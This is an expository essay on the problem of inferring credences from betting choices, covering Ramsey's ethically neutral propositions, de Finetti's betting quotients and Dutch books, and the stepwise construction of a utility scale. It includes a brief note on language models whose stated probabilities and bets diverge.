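# Ramsey's Ethically Neutral Proposition and the Problem of Reading Probability from Bets

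## Why accepting a bet does not reveal a probability

People's choices between options with uncertain results depend on how likely they think each result is and how much they want it. Decision theory, the study of how agents choose or ought to choose, treats both as quantities. An observer sees only the choice, and many different combinations of the two quantities fit the same choice. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, calls this difficulty by its usual name, the problem of "the simultaneous determination of belief and desire".

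Accepting a bet does not by itself reveal a probability. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, proposed a solution in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926 that was published in 1931, after his death at 26. His solution depends on what he called an ethically neutral proposition, meaning one whose truth or falsity makes no difference to how the agent values any relevant outcome. Two statisticians, Bruno de Finetti in Italy and Leonard Savage in the United States, also tried to derive probabilities from preferences between bets, but they used other methods.

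### Credence, utility and gambles

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone certain of rain tomorrow has credence 1 in rain, and someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has credence 0.5. If a person's credences obey the laws of probability and their credence in rain is 0.3, their credence in no rain is 0.7.

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. The same afternoon has different temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but if Monday's rise was twice Tuesday's on one scale, it was also twice Tuesday's on the other. Similarly, one can set the utility of losing a bet at 0 and of winning it at either 1 or 100 without changing anything about the agent.

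A gamble is an option that gives one prize if a proposition is true and another if it is false. A prize is whatever the agent receives, which Savage called a "consequence". The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that she will receive that prize. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the theory's slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Suppose a woman has credence 0.3 in a proposition p, and assigns a utility of 10 to a bicycle and 0 to getting nothing. The gamble "a bicycle if p, otherwise nothing" then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, so she should prefer it to a voucher with a utility of 2, but prefer a voucher with a utility of 4 to the gamble.

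### The acceptance condition

Now let c be the agent's credence in p, and write u(X) for the utility of a prize X. The agent can have a sure prize S, or a gamble that gives W if p is true and L if it is false. An agent who follows the slogan takes the gamble when

c × u(W) + (1 − c) × u(L) > u(S).

Subtracting u(L) from both sides gives a more useful form:

c × [u(W) − u(L)] > u(S) − u(L).

The bracket on the left is the utility the agent gains by winning rather than losing. The right side is the utility the agent gives up by turning down the sure prize, also measured relative to losing. So the agent gambles when credence times the utility to gain exceeds the utility at risk. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls a general version of this rule "naïve" expected utility theory because it excludes the possibility that the agent cares about p itself.

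A single acceptance only yields an inequality. To get an equation, an observer can raise or lower the sure prize until the agent is indifferent, meaning that the agent has no preference between the two options. (This is more than choosing each of them half the time, which an inattentive subject might do while preferring one.) At the point of indifference,

c = [u(S) − u(L)] / [u(W) − u(L)].

The arbitrary zero and unit of utility cancel out of the fraction, leaving one equation with a credence on one side and an unknown ratio of utilities on the other. Economists call a quantity identified when the observed choices are compatible with only one value of it. The credence is not identified here, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns.

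### Forty dollars for sure

Suppose a subject is indifferent between 40 dollars for sure and a gamble that pays 100 dollars if p is true and nothing otherwise. If her utility is linear in money, so that every extra dollar is worth as much to her as the one before, her credence in p is 40/100, or 0.40. This is the price divided by the payout, which de Finetti called a betting quotient.

For most people the hundredth dollar is worth less than the first. The square root is a simple utility function with this property. The first 25 dollars add 5 units of utility, and the next 75 add another 5. The utility of 40 dollars is then about 6.32 and that of 100 dollars is 10, so the subject's credence in p comes out at 0.63. If utility were instead proportional to money, the same choice at the same price would imply that she thinks p less likely than not, rather than more likely.

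A subject whose utility grows with the square of the money, so that large prizes attract her disproportionately, would have a credence of 0.16. In general, if utility is money raised to some positive power a, the credence is 0.4 raised to the power a, which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1, depending on a.

More questions help here. Suppose the observer also asks what sure sum the subject finds as good as 100 dollars if p is *false*. With linear utility, her credence in not-p is 0.60 and she should answer 60 dollars. With square-root utility, her credence in not-p is about 0.37, so the gamble has an expected utility of about 3.7, which is the utility of roughly 13.50 dollars. The two descriptions imply the same first price but very different second prices, so her answer can rule out at least one of them.

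But this inference assumes that her credences in p and not-p add up to 1, and that her utility curve for money is the same whether p is true or false. Without the assumption about money, we cannot determine her credence in p, however many more questions we ask her about p.

### Only the products matter

Suppose Anna has a credence of 0.5 in p and values a dollar equally whether p is true or false. Ben has a credence of 0.25 in p, but he values a dollar twice as much as Anna does if p is true, and two thirds as much as she does if p is false.

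| | If p is true | If p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: credence × weight | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Ben: credence × weight | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5 |

Suppose Anna and Ben are each offered a gamble that pays 100 dollars if p and 20 dollars otherwise. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 for Anna and 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 13.33 = 60 for Ben. A sure 55 dollars has an expected utility of 55 for each, so both prefer the gamble, and both become indifferent when the sure sum reaches 60. No other gamble on p will reveal the difference in their credences either, because expected utility depends only on each credence multiplied by its weight, and these products are the same for Anna and Ben.

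Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives a general method for changing an agent's credences without changing any of their choices. It applies to any agent who maximises expected utility and has some credence in every possible state. The agent's credences can be replaced with any others, provided none is zero, if the utility in each state is multiplied by the old credence divided by the new one. For Ben, the factors are 0.5/0.25 = 2 and 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. The method works for linear or curved utility and for any finite number of states. It would work even if the observer had the agent's ranking of every possible gamble on those states.

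Money can be worth more in one outcome than in another even in ordinary situations. In Tsakas's example, Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious neurological disease, has left a man paralysed, and an observer wants to know how likely his wife thinks it is that he will recover within the year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs 10,000 dollars and pays out 100,000 if he does not recover. She would lose 10,000 if he recovers and gain a net 90,000 if he does not. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, her credence in his recovery is 0.90. But perhaps money would mean more to her with a healthy husband to spend it with. If it would be worth twice as much, her credence is 9/11, or about 0.82; if nine times as much, it is 0.50. Tsakas points out that all these combinations of credence and value work equally well for predicting which policies she will buy, but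 they lead to different predictions about whether she will book a holiday for next summer.

Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives a more extreme case. A foreigner with a stake in another country's election consults a local expert. She believes that a certain candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no sum of money would matter to her if it happened. Even if her credence in his victory is 0.9, the weight she gives to money in that event is zero, so the product of the two is zero and she will pay nothing for a bet on him. If the foreigner went by her bets alone, they would conclude that she gives him no chance.

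People probably don't care how a coin lands, so it is natural to assume equal weights. But that is an assumption about what the agent wants, and it comes from common sense about coins rather than from the bets, which would look the same without it.

### Why look at choices at all

If bets are this ambiguous, the obvious alternative is to ask people what they believe. Baccelli calls this the direct approach and contrasts it with the betting approach, which appeals partly because it should pick out the beliefs an agent is ready to act on. Ramsey had a further reason for distrusting the direct question. He argued that a strong belief differs from a weak one in how far we would act on it. He thought it plainly false that the difference lies in the intensity of an accompanying feeling, since the beliefs we hold most firmly often come with almost no feeling: "No one feels strongly about things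 he takes for granted." When we seem to find the strength of a belief by looking inward, he held, we are really judging what we would do in hypothetical circumstances.

Ramsey compared measuring belief to the early study of electricity. Experimenters found that a wire joining plates of zinc and copper in acid deflected a nearby magnetic needle. They could only guess at what a current was, but they called it larger or smaller according to how far the needle moved. Ramsey proposed to measure belief by its effects in the same way. But the needle's movement also depends on its distance from the wire, so a physicist who does not know the distance cannot work out the current. Similarly, whether an agent accepts a bet depends on their utilities as well as their degree of belief, so an observer who does not know the utilities cannot work out the degree of belief.

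Ramsey also knew that he needed a theory to connect the effect with its cause. He assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to realise the objects of their desires. He granted that this psychology was by then "universally discarded", but kept it as a useful approximation, just as people still use Newtonian mechanics while knowing it to be false. Readers disagree about whether Ramsey was an operationalist, someone who holds that a quantity is no more than what its measuring procedure measures. Elliott finds operationalist sympathies in the essay, but also offers a more charitable reading on which credences cause behaviour. Bradley denies that Ramsey was an operationalist, because Ramsey saw how much one must already suppose about belief before one can measure it.

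If a credence is only a number that summarises someone's bets on p, then the record of those bets is complete, and 0.5 and 0.25 are two notations for the same facts. If a credence is a state that helps to cause the bets, then Anna and Ben believe different things and their bets fail to show it. Tsakas takes the causal view, or at least assumes that there is an actual belief for the observer to find. The holiday booking is a good reason to accept this assumption, since the wife's belief also affects choices that are not about insurance.

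This problem now arises in practice with language models. A model will state a probability when asked, but Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that the answer may have no connection to anything the model would decide. They argue that any particular utility function is hard to justify for a language model, whereas experimenters can usually assume that people want more money rather than less. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask what to make of a model that gives an event a probability of 60% and then rejects a bet on it at two to one. At face value, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 for every unit staked. The model may have acted on a credence other than 0.6, or it may not value the payoffs at face value, and the refusal does not show which. Smolin and Wilder found that differences between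 betting and other framings were largely absent in the strongest models they tested. Small models are much less consistent. When Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, prompted six of them to answer without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability it had just stated, given the costs in the prompt. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's confidence in an answer, measured beforehand, predicts whether it will answer or abstain when it has the option.

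### Three ways out

To infer a credence from choices, then, an observer has to hold something else fixed. De Finetti held the value of money fixed. Over a small enough range of stakes, a smooth utility curve is nearly straight, so the price an agent thinks fair, divided by the payout, can serve as the credence. Ramsey instead fixed a single credence. He looked for an ethically neutral proposition that the agent thinks exactly as likely as not, used gambles on it to measure utilities, and then used the utilities to measure the agent's other credences. Savage allowed the agent any attitude to risk but, as Baccelli observes, it has to be the same in every state of the world. Reading the probability in Savage's theorem as the agent's actual credence requires the stronger assumption of state-independent utility, that is, that a prize is worth the same to the agent whichever way the uncertain event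 turns out.

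## Small stakes: de Finetti's betting quotients

In de Finetti's method, an experimenter bets with a subject to measure her credence in some event E. Gillies (2000) sets out the rules in *The subjective theory*. The subject names a number q. The experimenter then chooses an amount S, and the subject pays q × S in exchange for S if E happens. The experimenter may also make S negative, in which case the subject receives the price and pays out if E happens. If she names 0.3 for rain tomorrow, the experimenter can sell her a ticket for 30 dollars that pays 100 if it rains, or buy the same ticket from her for 30. De Finetti took q, her betting quotient, as her credence in rain.

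The method is easy to use. According to Gillies, de Finetti had his students name betting quotients for Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew more about football than anyone else.

The subject has to name her price before she knows which side she will be on. If she knew she was buying, she would name a low price, and if she knew she was selling, a high one. Gillies compares her to a share dealer. When a customer wants to sell, the dealer has a reason to quote a little less than he thinks the shares are worth, but when the customer has not said whether he is buying or selling, the dealer has to give his true opinion. (Real dealers, as Gillies admits, quote one price for buying and another for selling.)

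This argument doesn't quite show that the subject should name her credence. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide who buys. Whatever number she names, she expects to gain on one side exactly what she expects to lose on the other, so she has no reason to prefer one number to another. Naming her credence is only the safest policy, because it's the one price at which she doesn't expect to lose on either side. If the experimenter chooses instead, and she can guess his opinion, she can do better by misreporting her own. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.5 and she is sure that his is 0.8. If she names 0.75, he will buy, and she expects to make 25 cents on every dollar of payout.

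De Finetti came to share this worry. In one of his last papers, from 1981, he wrote that betting, "strictly speaking, does not pertain to probability but to the Theory of Games". By then he preferred scoring rules, which need no opponent. The subject names a number q and receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if E happens and q² if it doesn't. If her credence is 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for naming 0.7, 0.25 for naming 0.5 and 0.30 for naming 1, so she minimizes her expected penalty by naming her actual credence. But the experimenter still has to choose what the subject loses, and if it is money, the difficulties with money discussed below apply to scoring rules too.

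### Coherence

If betting quotients are to serve as credences, they should at least behave like probabilities. De Finetti argued that anyone whose quotients don't can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose a student's quotients are 0.5 for a home win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.3 for an away win. At those prices, the experimenter sells her a ticket on each result that pays 100 dollars if that result occurs. She pays 50 + 30 + 30 = 110 dollars and collects 100, so she loses 10 dollars however the match ends. A set of bets on which the subject loses whatever happens is called a Dutch book. If her quotients had added up to 0.9, the experimenter would have bought all three tickets from her for 90 dollars and collected 100.

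Suppose she names 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 instead. Whatever stakes the experimenter chooses, positive or negative, his gains under the three results average zero when weighted by her quotients. This is because the prices he collects equal the weighted average of what he pays out. Three numbers with a weighted average of zero cannot all be positive, so he makes no profit on at least one result.

A set of prices is coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. The coherence theorem states that prices are coherent exactly when some assignment of probabilities to all combinations of the events agrees with every price. Gillies calls this the Ramsey–De Finetti theorem, since both reached it independently. It also covers conditional bets, in which everyone gets their money back if the condition fails. If the subject names 0.5 for F, and 0.4 for E on condition that F happens, she must name 0.2 for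 E and F together to be coherent.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) gives a modern statement of the theorem for any finite collection of events, and measures how incoherent a set of prices is by the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per dollar of total stake. The student's first set of prices guaranteed an opponent 10 dollars on tickets with a total face value of 300 dollars, or about 0.033 per dollar. A computer can find this number quickly by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The calculation requires only the prices and the logical relations between the events, so it can be done before the match is played.

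So a finite set of answers can show that someone's prices behave like probabilities, but not that they are her credences. Ben, who bets on p exactly as Anna does, has a betting quotient of 0.5 for p and 0.5 for not-p. Nobody can make a Dutch book against him, but his credences are 0.25 and 0.75. A student who copied the porter's prices would also pass the test.

### Why small stakes help

The Dutch book argument adds up sums of money as if every dollar counted the same, so it assumes that utility is linear in money. Diecidue and Wakker (2002) call this assumption the main restriction of the principle behind the argument, but consider it reasonable for small stakes.

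To see why, let w be the subject's wealth, c her credence in E and u her utility for money. If she buys a ticket that pays S, the price q × S is fair to her when

c × u(w + S − qS) + (1 − c) × u(w − qS) = u(w).

If S is small, a smooth curve is nearly straight over the range of the bet, so every dollar she might win or lose is worth about the same to her, say m units of utility. Winning adds m(1 − q)S and losing takes away mqS, so the price is fair when

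c × m(1 − q)S = (1 − c) × mqS.

m and S cancel, leaving q = c, so the experimenter doesn't need to know m or anything else about the shape of the curve.

Logarithmic utility shows how small the stakes have to be. On this curve, two increases in a person's wealth add the same utility if they multiply it by the same factor. In an example from Angelini and Maturo's *The Monetary Scale and the Scale of Utility* (2016), going from 12.80 to 32 adds as much utility as going from 102.40 to 256, since both multiply the sum by 2.5. They recommend applying the curve to a person's whole fortune rather than to the gain alone.

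Suppose the subject has 1,000 dollars and a credence of 0.5 in E. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the sums, so a price of x for a ticket that pays S is fair when (1,000 − x + S) × (1,000 − x) = 1,000². For a payout of 1,000 dollars, the fair price is about 382 dollars, which leaves her with about 1,618 dollars if she wins and 618 if she loses. A similar calculation gives the lowest price at which she would sell the ticket.

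| Payout | Highest buying price, per dollar of payout | Lowest selling price, per dollar of payout |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.382 | 0.618 |
| 100 | 0.4875 | 0.5125 |
| 10 | 0.4988 | 0.5012 |

Between the two smaller payouts, cutting the stake to a tenth cuts the error to a tenth. At a payout of 10 dollars, the experimenter would misjudge her credence by little more than a tenth of a percentage point.

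The selling prices matter because de Finetti's subject has to name a single price for both buying and selling. For a payout of 1,000 dollars, she wants to buy at anything below 0.382 and sell at anything above 0.618, and in between she would rather not bet. The experimenter can insist on a single price, but no price she names will leave her indifferent between buying, selling and not betting. For a payout of 10 dollars, the two prices are nearly equal.

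In *Theory of Probability* (1970), de Finetti called the assumption the "hypothesis of rigidity". Someone who is rigid in the face of risk values gambles in money alone, so ten identical tickets are worth exactly ten times as much to her as one. The logarithmic subject would pay 48.75 dollars for one ticket with a payout of 100, but only 382 for ten of them together, rather than 487.50. Angelini and Maturo stress that, for de Finetti, prices add exactly, not approximately. Prices on the money scale do add exactly, but only because the definition describes a risk-neutral subject. Real people are at best roughly risk-neutral, and only when the sums don't matter much to them. De Finetti was comfortable with idealisation. He had written in 1931 that anyone who applies mathematics must act as though measured quantities had precise values, and that this fiction was "very fruitful".

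### Losses that count double

A curve looks straight from close up only if it has no corner at the point in question. Suppose that each dollar the subject loses, compared with what she has now, matters twice as much to her as each dollar she gains. Psychologists call this pattern loss aversion. If her credence in E is 0.5, a ticket that pays S has a fair buying price when

0.5 × (1 − q)S = 0.5 × 2 × qS.

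S cancels again, but this time q is 1/3. She will pay at most a third of the payout, whether it is 1,000 dollars or one cent. If the experimenter relied on small stakes, he would conclude that she thinks a fair coin has a one-in-three chance of landing heads. In general, a buyer like this with credence c has a quotient of c/(2 − c), so she will pay half the payout only for an event she thinks is at least two-thirds likely.

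Her lowest selling price is 2/3, also at every stake. An experimenter who asked for both prices would notice a gap that doesn't close as the stakes shrink. He could correct for it if he assumed that she weighs losses by the same factor on both sides. Her buying price corresponds to odds of 1 to 2 and her selling price to odds of 2 to 1. Multiplying the odds and taking the square root gives even odds, which match her credence. But small stakes were supposed to remove the need for assumptions about how she values gains and losses.

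A smooth but sharply bent utility curve could explain the same low price only if the person were also absurdly cautious about larger gambles. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) discusses the theorem that shows this, which the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Exponential utility is an easy example, because a person with that curve has the same attitude to a given gamble however rich she is. If the curve bends just enough that, with a credence of 0.5, she will pay no more than a third of a 10-dollar payout, she will also refuse an even chance of losing 5 dollars or winning any sum, however large.

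Diecidue and Wakker cite Rabin's theorem in support of small stakes, because it implies that any plausible utility curve is almost straight over small amounts. They are right about the curve, but if people still turn down favourable small bets, something other than a smooth utility curve is affecting their choices, and de Finetti's procedure cannot remove it.

### Ramsey's objections to money bets

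Ramsey considered the betting method "fundamentally sound" but inexact, partly because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many, and partly because people may have a "special eagerness or reluctance to bet", since some enjoy the excitement and others dislike it. He also suspected that the offer of a bet could change the opinion it was meant to measure. He saw that small stakes would deal with the value of money, but he thought "reluctance to bother about trifles" would then spoil the measurement.

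This is a good objection because a smaller payout reduces the error from diminishing marginal utility but increases the error from a dislike of betting. If the subject with 1,000 dollars and logarithmic utility would pay one dollar to avoid the nuisance of betting, her buying price for each ticket falls by a dollar. At a payout of 1,000 dollars, this barely changes her quotient, which falls from 0.382 to 0.381. At a payout of 100 it falls from 0.4875 to 0.4775, and at a payout of 10 from 0.4988 to 0.3988. At a payout of one dollar, she would want 50 cents to take the ticket. The best payout for measuring her credence is about 90 dollars, and even then her quotient is only 0.478.

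Gillies thinks the experimenter can find a stake small enough to do the subject no financial harm but large enough to make her think seriously about the bet. A stake of 500 pounds would be unreasonable for someone whose entire savings are 500 pounds, but not for a billionaire. The subject may also be happy to cooperate, since she has agreed to take part. The numbers above partly support Gillies, since an error of two percentage points is tolerable for most purposes. But the experimenter would already need to know how much the subject disliked betting and how her utility curved to work out that 90 dollars was the best payout.

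A love of gambling can be harder to deal with than a dislike of it. If the thrill is worth a dollar to the subject whatever the stake, her prices are a dollar too high, and larger stakes will shrink the error in her quotient. If the thrill grows in proportion to the payout, her quotient is too high by the same amount at every stake.

### Stakes the subject already has

So far, the subject's fortune has depended on E only through the bet. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, considered all the uncertainties that affect an expert's fortune and found that de Finetti's hypothesis of rigidity was not enough to remove the influence of utility.

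Suppose a shareholder with logarithmic utility has a credence of 0.5 that a merger will go through. She will have 2,000 dollars if it does and 1,000 if it doesn't. With twice the money, she values an extra dollar half as much. If a small ticket pays out when the merger goes through and q is its price per dollar of payout, the ticket is fair to her when 0.5 × ½ × (1 − q) = 0.5 × q, which makes q equal to 1/3. Shrinking the ticket doesn't bring q closer to 0.5, because 1,000 dollars of her wealth still depends on the merger. If the merger were going to halve her savings instead of doubling them, she would pay 2/3 per dollar of payout. People similarly pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

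She will pay the same price as the subject who counts losses double, but she will also sell small tickets at about 1/3. She will buy or sell a ticket on the merger's failure at about 2/3. Her prices add up to 1 and are coherent, so neither looking for a Dutch book nor comparing her buying and selling prices will reveal that her credence is 0.5.

Kadane and Winkler therefore propose an "extended hypothesis of rigidity". It requires that the payoffs be small and that the expert's fortune, apart from what she earns from the experiment, be independent of the events in question. This excludes the shareholder, and it may exclude many experts whose jobs or investments depend on the subject they know best. Independence is also difficult to check, because it presumably depends on whether the expert herself thinks the event and her fortune are connected. The experimenter would then need to know some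 of her credences before he could measure the others.

A dollar can also be worth more in one case than in another even when the bettor's fortune is independent of the event. The wife in Tsakas's example might have the same bank balance whether or not her husband recovers, and still have more use for money if he does.

### Betting in units of utility

De Finetti had early doubts about using money to measure probability. In his best-known paper, from 1937, he called it "trivial and obvious" that bets reveal a person's probabilities, but he began by comparing which events are more probable, partly to keep money out of it. In a footnote added in 1964, he wrote that his formulation would be better in terms of expected utilities, like Ramsey's.

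In *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, Berkovitz takes these doubts as evidence that de Finetti never meant bets to define probability, although he often spoke of an "operational definition". Under such a definition, the subject who counts losses double would have a probability of heads of 1/3 when she bought and 2/3 when she sold, and neither value would be an error. *Theory of Probability* supports Berkovitz's reading, since de Finetti wrote there of using observable decisions to test opinions "which are not directly observable". Gillies, by contrast, regards the betting scheme as an operational definition and prefers to keep the stakes in money.

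The experimenter could avoid the need for small stakes by measuring the bets in utility instead of money. Suppose the logarithmic subject has 1,000 dollars and can pay 500 for a ticket that pays 1,500 if E happens. Her betting quotient in money is 1/3. She will end up with either 2,000 dollars or 500, and doubling her wealth adds as much utility as halving it removes. If she finds the price fair, she is risking one unit of utility to gain one, so her quotient in utility is 1/2, which matches her credence.

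The experimenter can do this conversion only if he already knows her wealth and the shape of her curve. Gillies thinks it virtually impossible to measure utility satisfactorily, and doubts that anyone can compare the pleasure of an hour's swimming with that of an hour's reading. That doubt seems overstated, since people make some such comparison when they choose to spend a free hour swimming rather than reading. A better reason for caution is that an experimenter would normally find the curve by offering the subject gambles, which brings back the original problem.

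The units must also be worth the same to the bettor whichever way the event turns out. The experimenter could arrange this for the shareholder by paying twice as many dollars if the merger goes through, provided he knew about her shares. To do the same for Ben, he would have to know that a dollar is worth three times as much to Ben if p is true, and he cannot learn this from Ben's bets on p.

An experimenter can avoid measuring the curve by paying the subject in raffle tickets for a single fixed prize. If ten tickets give her twice the chance of winning that five do, they are worth twice as much to her, whatever the shape of her utility curve for money. But this assumes that she believes the stated chances, so the experimenter has to take a range of her credences for granted, while Ramsey needed only one.

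## Ramsey's procedure, step by step

Ramsey first measured utilities, using gambles on an ethically neutral proposition, and then measured credences. He set out the method in a few pages and, as Elliott remarks, rarely explained why he took a step, so later writers have had to supply much of the reasoning. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, points out that Ramsey first tried out expected utility on a simpler case, about when it is worth the trouble to ask for directions on an unknown road. There he assumed that goods can be measured and added up, but he then designed a procedure that doesn't need this assumption.

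### Ranking the outcomes

Ramsey's outcomes are whole courses of the world rather than sums of money. He imagined an experimenter who "had the power of the Almighty" and could offer a subject any future he liked. Her choices would reveal how she ranked them. A hundred dollars may be worth more to someone who is about to go on holiday, but a whole course of the world already specifies whether she goes. In this section's example, "100 dollars" is short for a future in which the subject, Clara, has 100 dollars more than she has now.

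A subject who believed in the experimenter's powers would probably revise many of her other beliefs too. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher who developed a rival theory of decision, objected that Ramsey's procedure would therefore disturb the credences it was supposed to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) compares this to a cold thermometer slightly cooling the hot liquid it measures. The cooling rarely matters, but believing in an almighty experimenter would disturb the subject's credences a lot. Ramsey had made a similar complaint about money bets but didn't notice that it applied to his own method, or perhaps thought he could answer it.

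Bradley suggests that the experimenter should ask the subject to choose as if the offers were real. The subject then has to work out what she would prefer. A behaviourist would reject this method because it relies on introspection, but Bradley sees no reason for Ramsey to reject it, since Ramsey already relied on people's judgements about what they would do in hypothetical circumstances.

Clara prefers 100 dollars to 30, 30 to 10, and 10 to nothing. Utilities of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 fit this ranking, but so do 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0. A ranking gives only the order, and Ramsey noted that on this evidence alone it would be meaningless to call one difference in value equal to another. To compare differences, the experimenter has to offer Clara gambles, but her choices between them also depend on her credences.

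### Ethically neutral propositions

A gamble's condition can change what its prizes are worth. In an example of Elliott's, a gamble gives an agent either a puppy or a kitten, depending on whether puppies spread disease and kittens don't. If she gets the puppy when this proposition is true, it may make her ill. She may value that much less than getting a puppy when the proposition is false, so the experimenter can't treat "a puppy" as the same prize in both cases.

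Ramsey avoided this difficulty with propositions he called ethically neutral. Suppes notes that Ramsey used "good" and "bad" only for what a person desires or is averse to, so "ethically" has nothing to do with morals here. Ramsey defined a proposition p as neutral for a subject if she values equally any two worlds that differ only in whether p is true.

This definition depends on Ludwig Wittgenstein's theory that every proposition is built out of atomic ones that can be true or false independently of each other, so two worlds can differ in only one atomic proposition. Ramsey counted a compound proposition as neutral if all its atomic parts were neutral. He thought he could restate his method without Wittgenstein's theory, and later versions don't use it. On the modern definition, p is ethically neutral if, for every outcome A that leaves p open, the subject is indifferent between A, A with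 p true, and A with p false. Philosophers disagree about whether any proposition meets this definition, but the proposition that a coin lands heads is an obvious candidate, and Clara doesn't care how the coin lands.

An outcome that "leaves p open" differs from the outcomes Ramsey started with, which were complete courses of the world and so settled everything, including how the coin lands. If "100 dollars" were a complete world in which the coin lands heads, nobody could offer it as the prize for tails. Ramsey therefore added in a footnote that some of his outcomes must be "so far undefined as to be compatible with both".

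### The exchange test

To find out whether Clara has a credence of one half in heads, the experimenter offers her a choice between two bets. The first pays 100 dollars if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The second pays 100 dollars if it lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. If her credence in heads were 0.6, she would think the first bet had a 60% chance of paying and the second a 40% chance, so she would prefer the first. But she is indifferent between the bets. Since she isn't indifferent between 100 dollars and nothing, Ramsey would conclude that her credence in heads is one half.

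MacBride, Marion and colleagues (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, write out the proof. Let A and B be two prizes of unequal utility, and let c be the subject's credence in p. If she wins A when p is true, what she has is A together with p, so the proof must start from the utilities of these combinations. Her indifference between "A if p, B if not" and "B if p, A if not" means that

c × u(A & p) + (1 − c) × u(B & not-p) = c × u(B & p) + (1 − c) × u(A & not-p).

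Neutrality comes in at this line. If p is ethically neutral, u(A & p) and u(A & not-p) are both equal to u(A), and the same holds for B. The equation becomes

c × u(A) + (1 − c) × u(B) = c × u(B) + (1 − c) × u(A),

and moving everything to the left gives

(2c − 1) × [u(A) − u(B)] = 0.

The bracket isn't zero, because A and B are unequal. So 2c − 1 must be zero, and c is one half.

Without neutrality, the most one can get from the first line is

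c / (1 − c) = [u(A & not-p) − u(B & not-p)] / [u(A & p) − u(B & p)].

The right side is one, and the credence one half, only if the utility gap between A and B is the same whether p is true or false. This condition is slightly weaker than ethical neutrality, because if p's truth added the same amount of utility to every prize, that amount would cancel out and the test would still work.

Ben thinks p is 25% likely but values a dollar three times as much if p is true. The expected utility of 100 dollars if p is 0.25 × 200 = 50, and that of 100 dollars if not-p is 0.75 × 66.67 = 50. He is indifferent between the two bets, so he passes the exchange test, and an experimenter who forgot about neutrality would wrongly record a credence of one half. To catch the mistake, the experimenter would have to ask Ben whether he prefers 100 dollars with p true or 100 dollars with p false. No bet on p includes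 that choice, which is one reason Ramsey needed an experimenter who could offer whole worlds.

The proof also assumes that one pair of prizes is enough. Suppose Clara were indifferent to whether she got 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails or the reverse, but preferred 60 dollars on heads and 10 on tails to the reverse. Her credence in heads would then be one half according to the first pair and more than one half according to the second. Ramsey wrote that he assumed "by an axiom" that what holds for one pair holds for all. As Elliott points out, Ramsey never listed this axiom, and it doesn't seem to follow from the ones he did list.

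Someone who values all outcomes equally can't take the test. The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. He presumably still thinks some things are more likely than others, but his preferences don't reveal this. Elliott, in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, replies that the monk is a problem only for those who think credences are nothing more than preferences. If a credence is a state that typically affects choices when combined with desires, the monk can have one even though he has no desires for it to combine with. Ramsey's method still couldn't measure it.

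### Building the utility scale

The experimenter can now compare differences in utility by using a neutral proposition p in which the subject has credence one half. Ramsey defines the difference between A and B as equal to the difference between C and D when the subject is indifferent between "A if p, D if not" and "B if p, C if not".

The pairing looks odd at first, but the reason for it is simple. Both gambles have the same odds, so every utility is multiplied by one half, and her indifference means that

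½ × u(A) + ½ × u(D) = ½ × u(B) + ½ × u(C).

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Her credence has dropped out, and only utilities remain.

In the simplest case, Clara finds "100 dollars if heads, nothing if tails" exactly as good as 30 dollars for sure. The sure prize amounts to 30 dollars if heads and 30 dollars if tails, so by Ramsey's definition the step from 30 to 100 dollars is worth as much to her as the step from nothing to 30. If the utility of nothing is set at 0 and that of 100 dollars at 1, the utility of 30 dollars is 0.5. The experimenter then repeats the question with other pairs of prizes, and each answer identifies a new sum whose utility is halfway between those of two earlier sums.

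| Gamble on the coin | Sure sum Clara finds equally good | Utility of that sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars or nothing | 30 dollars | 0.5 |
| 30 dollars or nothing | 10 dollars | 0.25 |
| 100 dollars or 30 dollars | 60 dollars | 0.75 |

He can keep halving until the scale is as fine as he likes. To extend it upwards, he looks for a sum such that Clara finds an even chance of winning it exactly as good as 100 dollars for sure. If that sum is 350 dollars, its utility is 2. To extend it downwards, he looks for a loss that makes her indifferent between having no bet and having one in which she wins 100 dollars on heads and takes the loss on tails. If that loss is 30 dollars, losing 30 dollars has a utility of −1.

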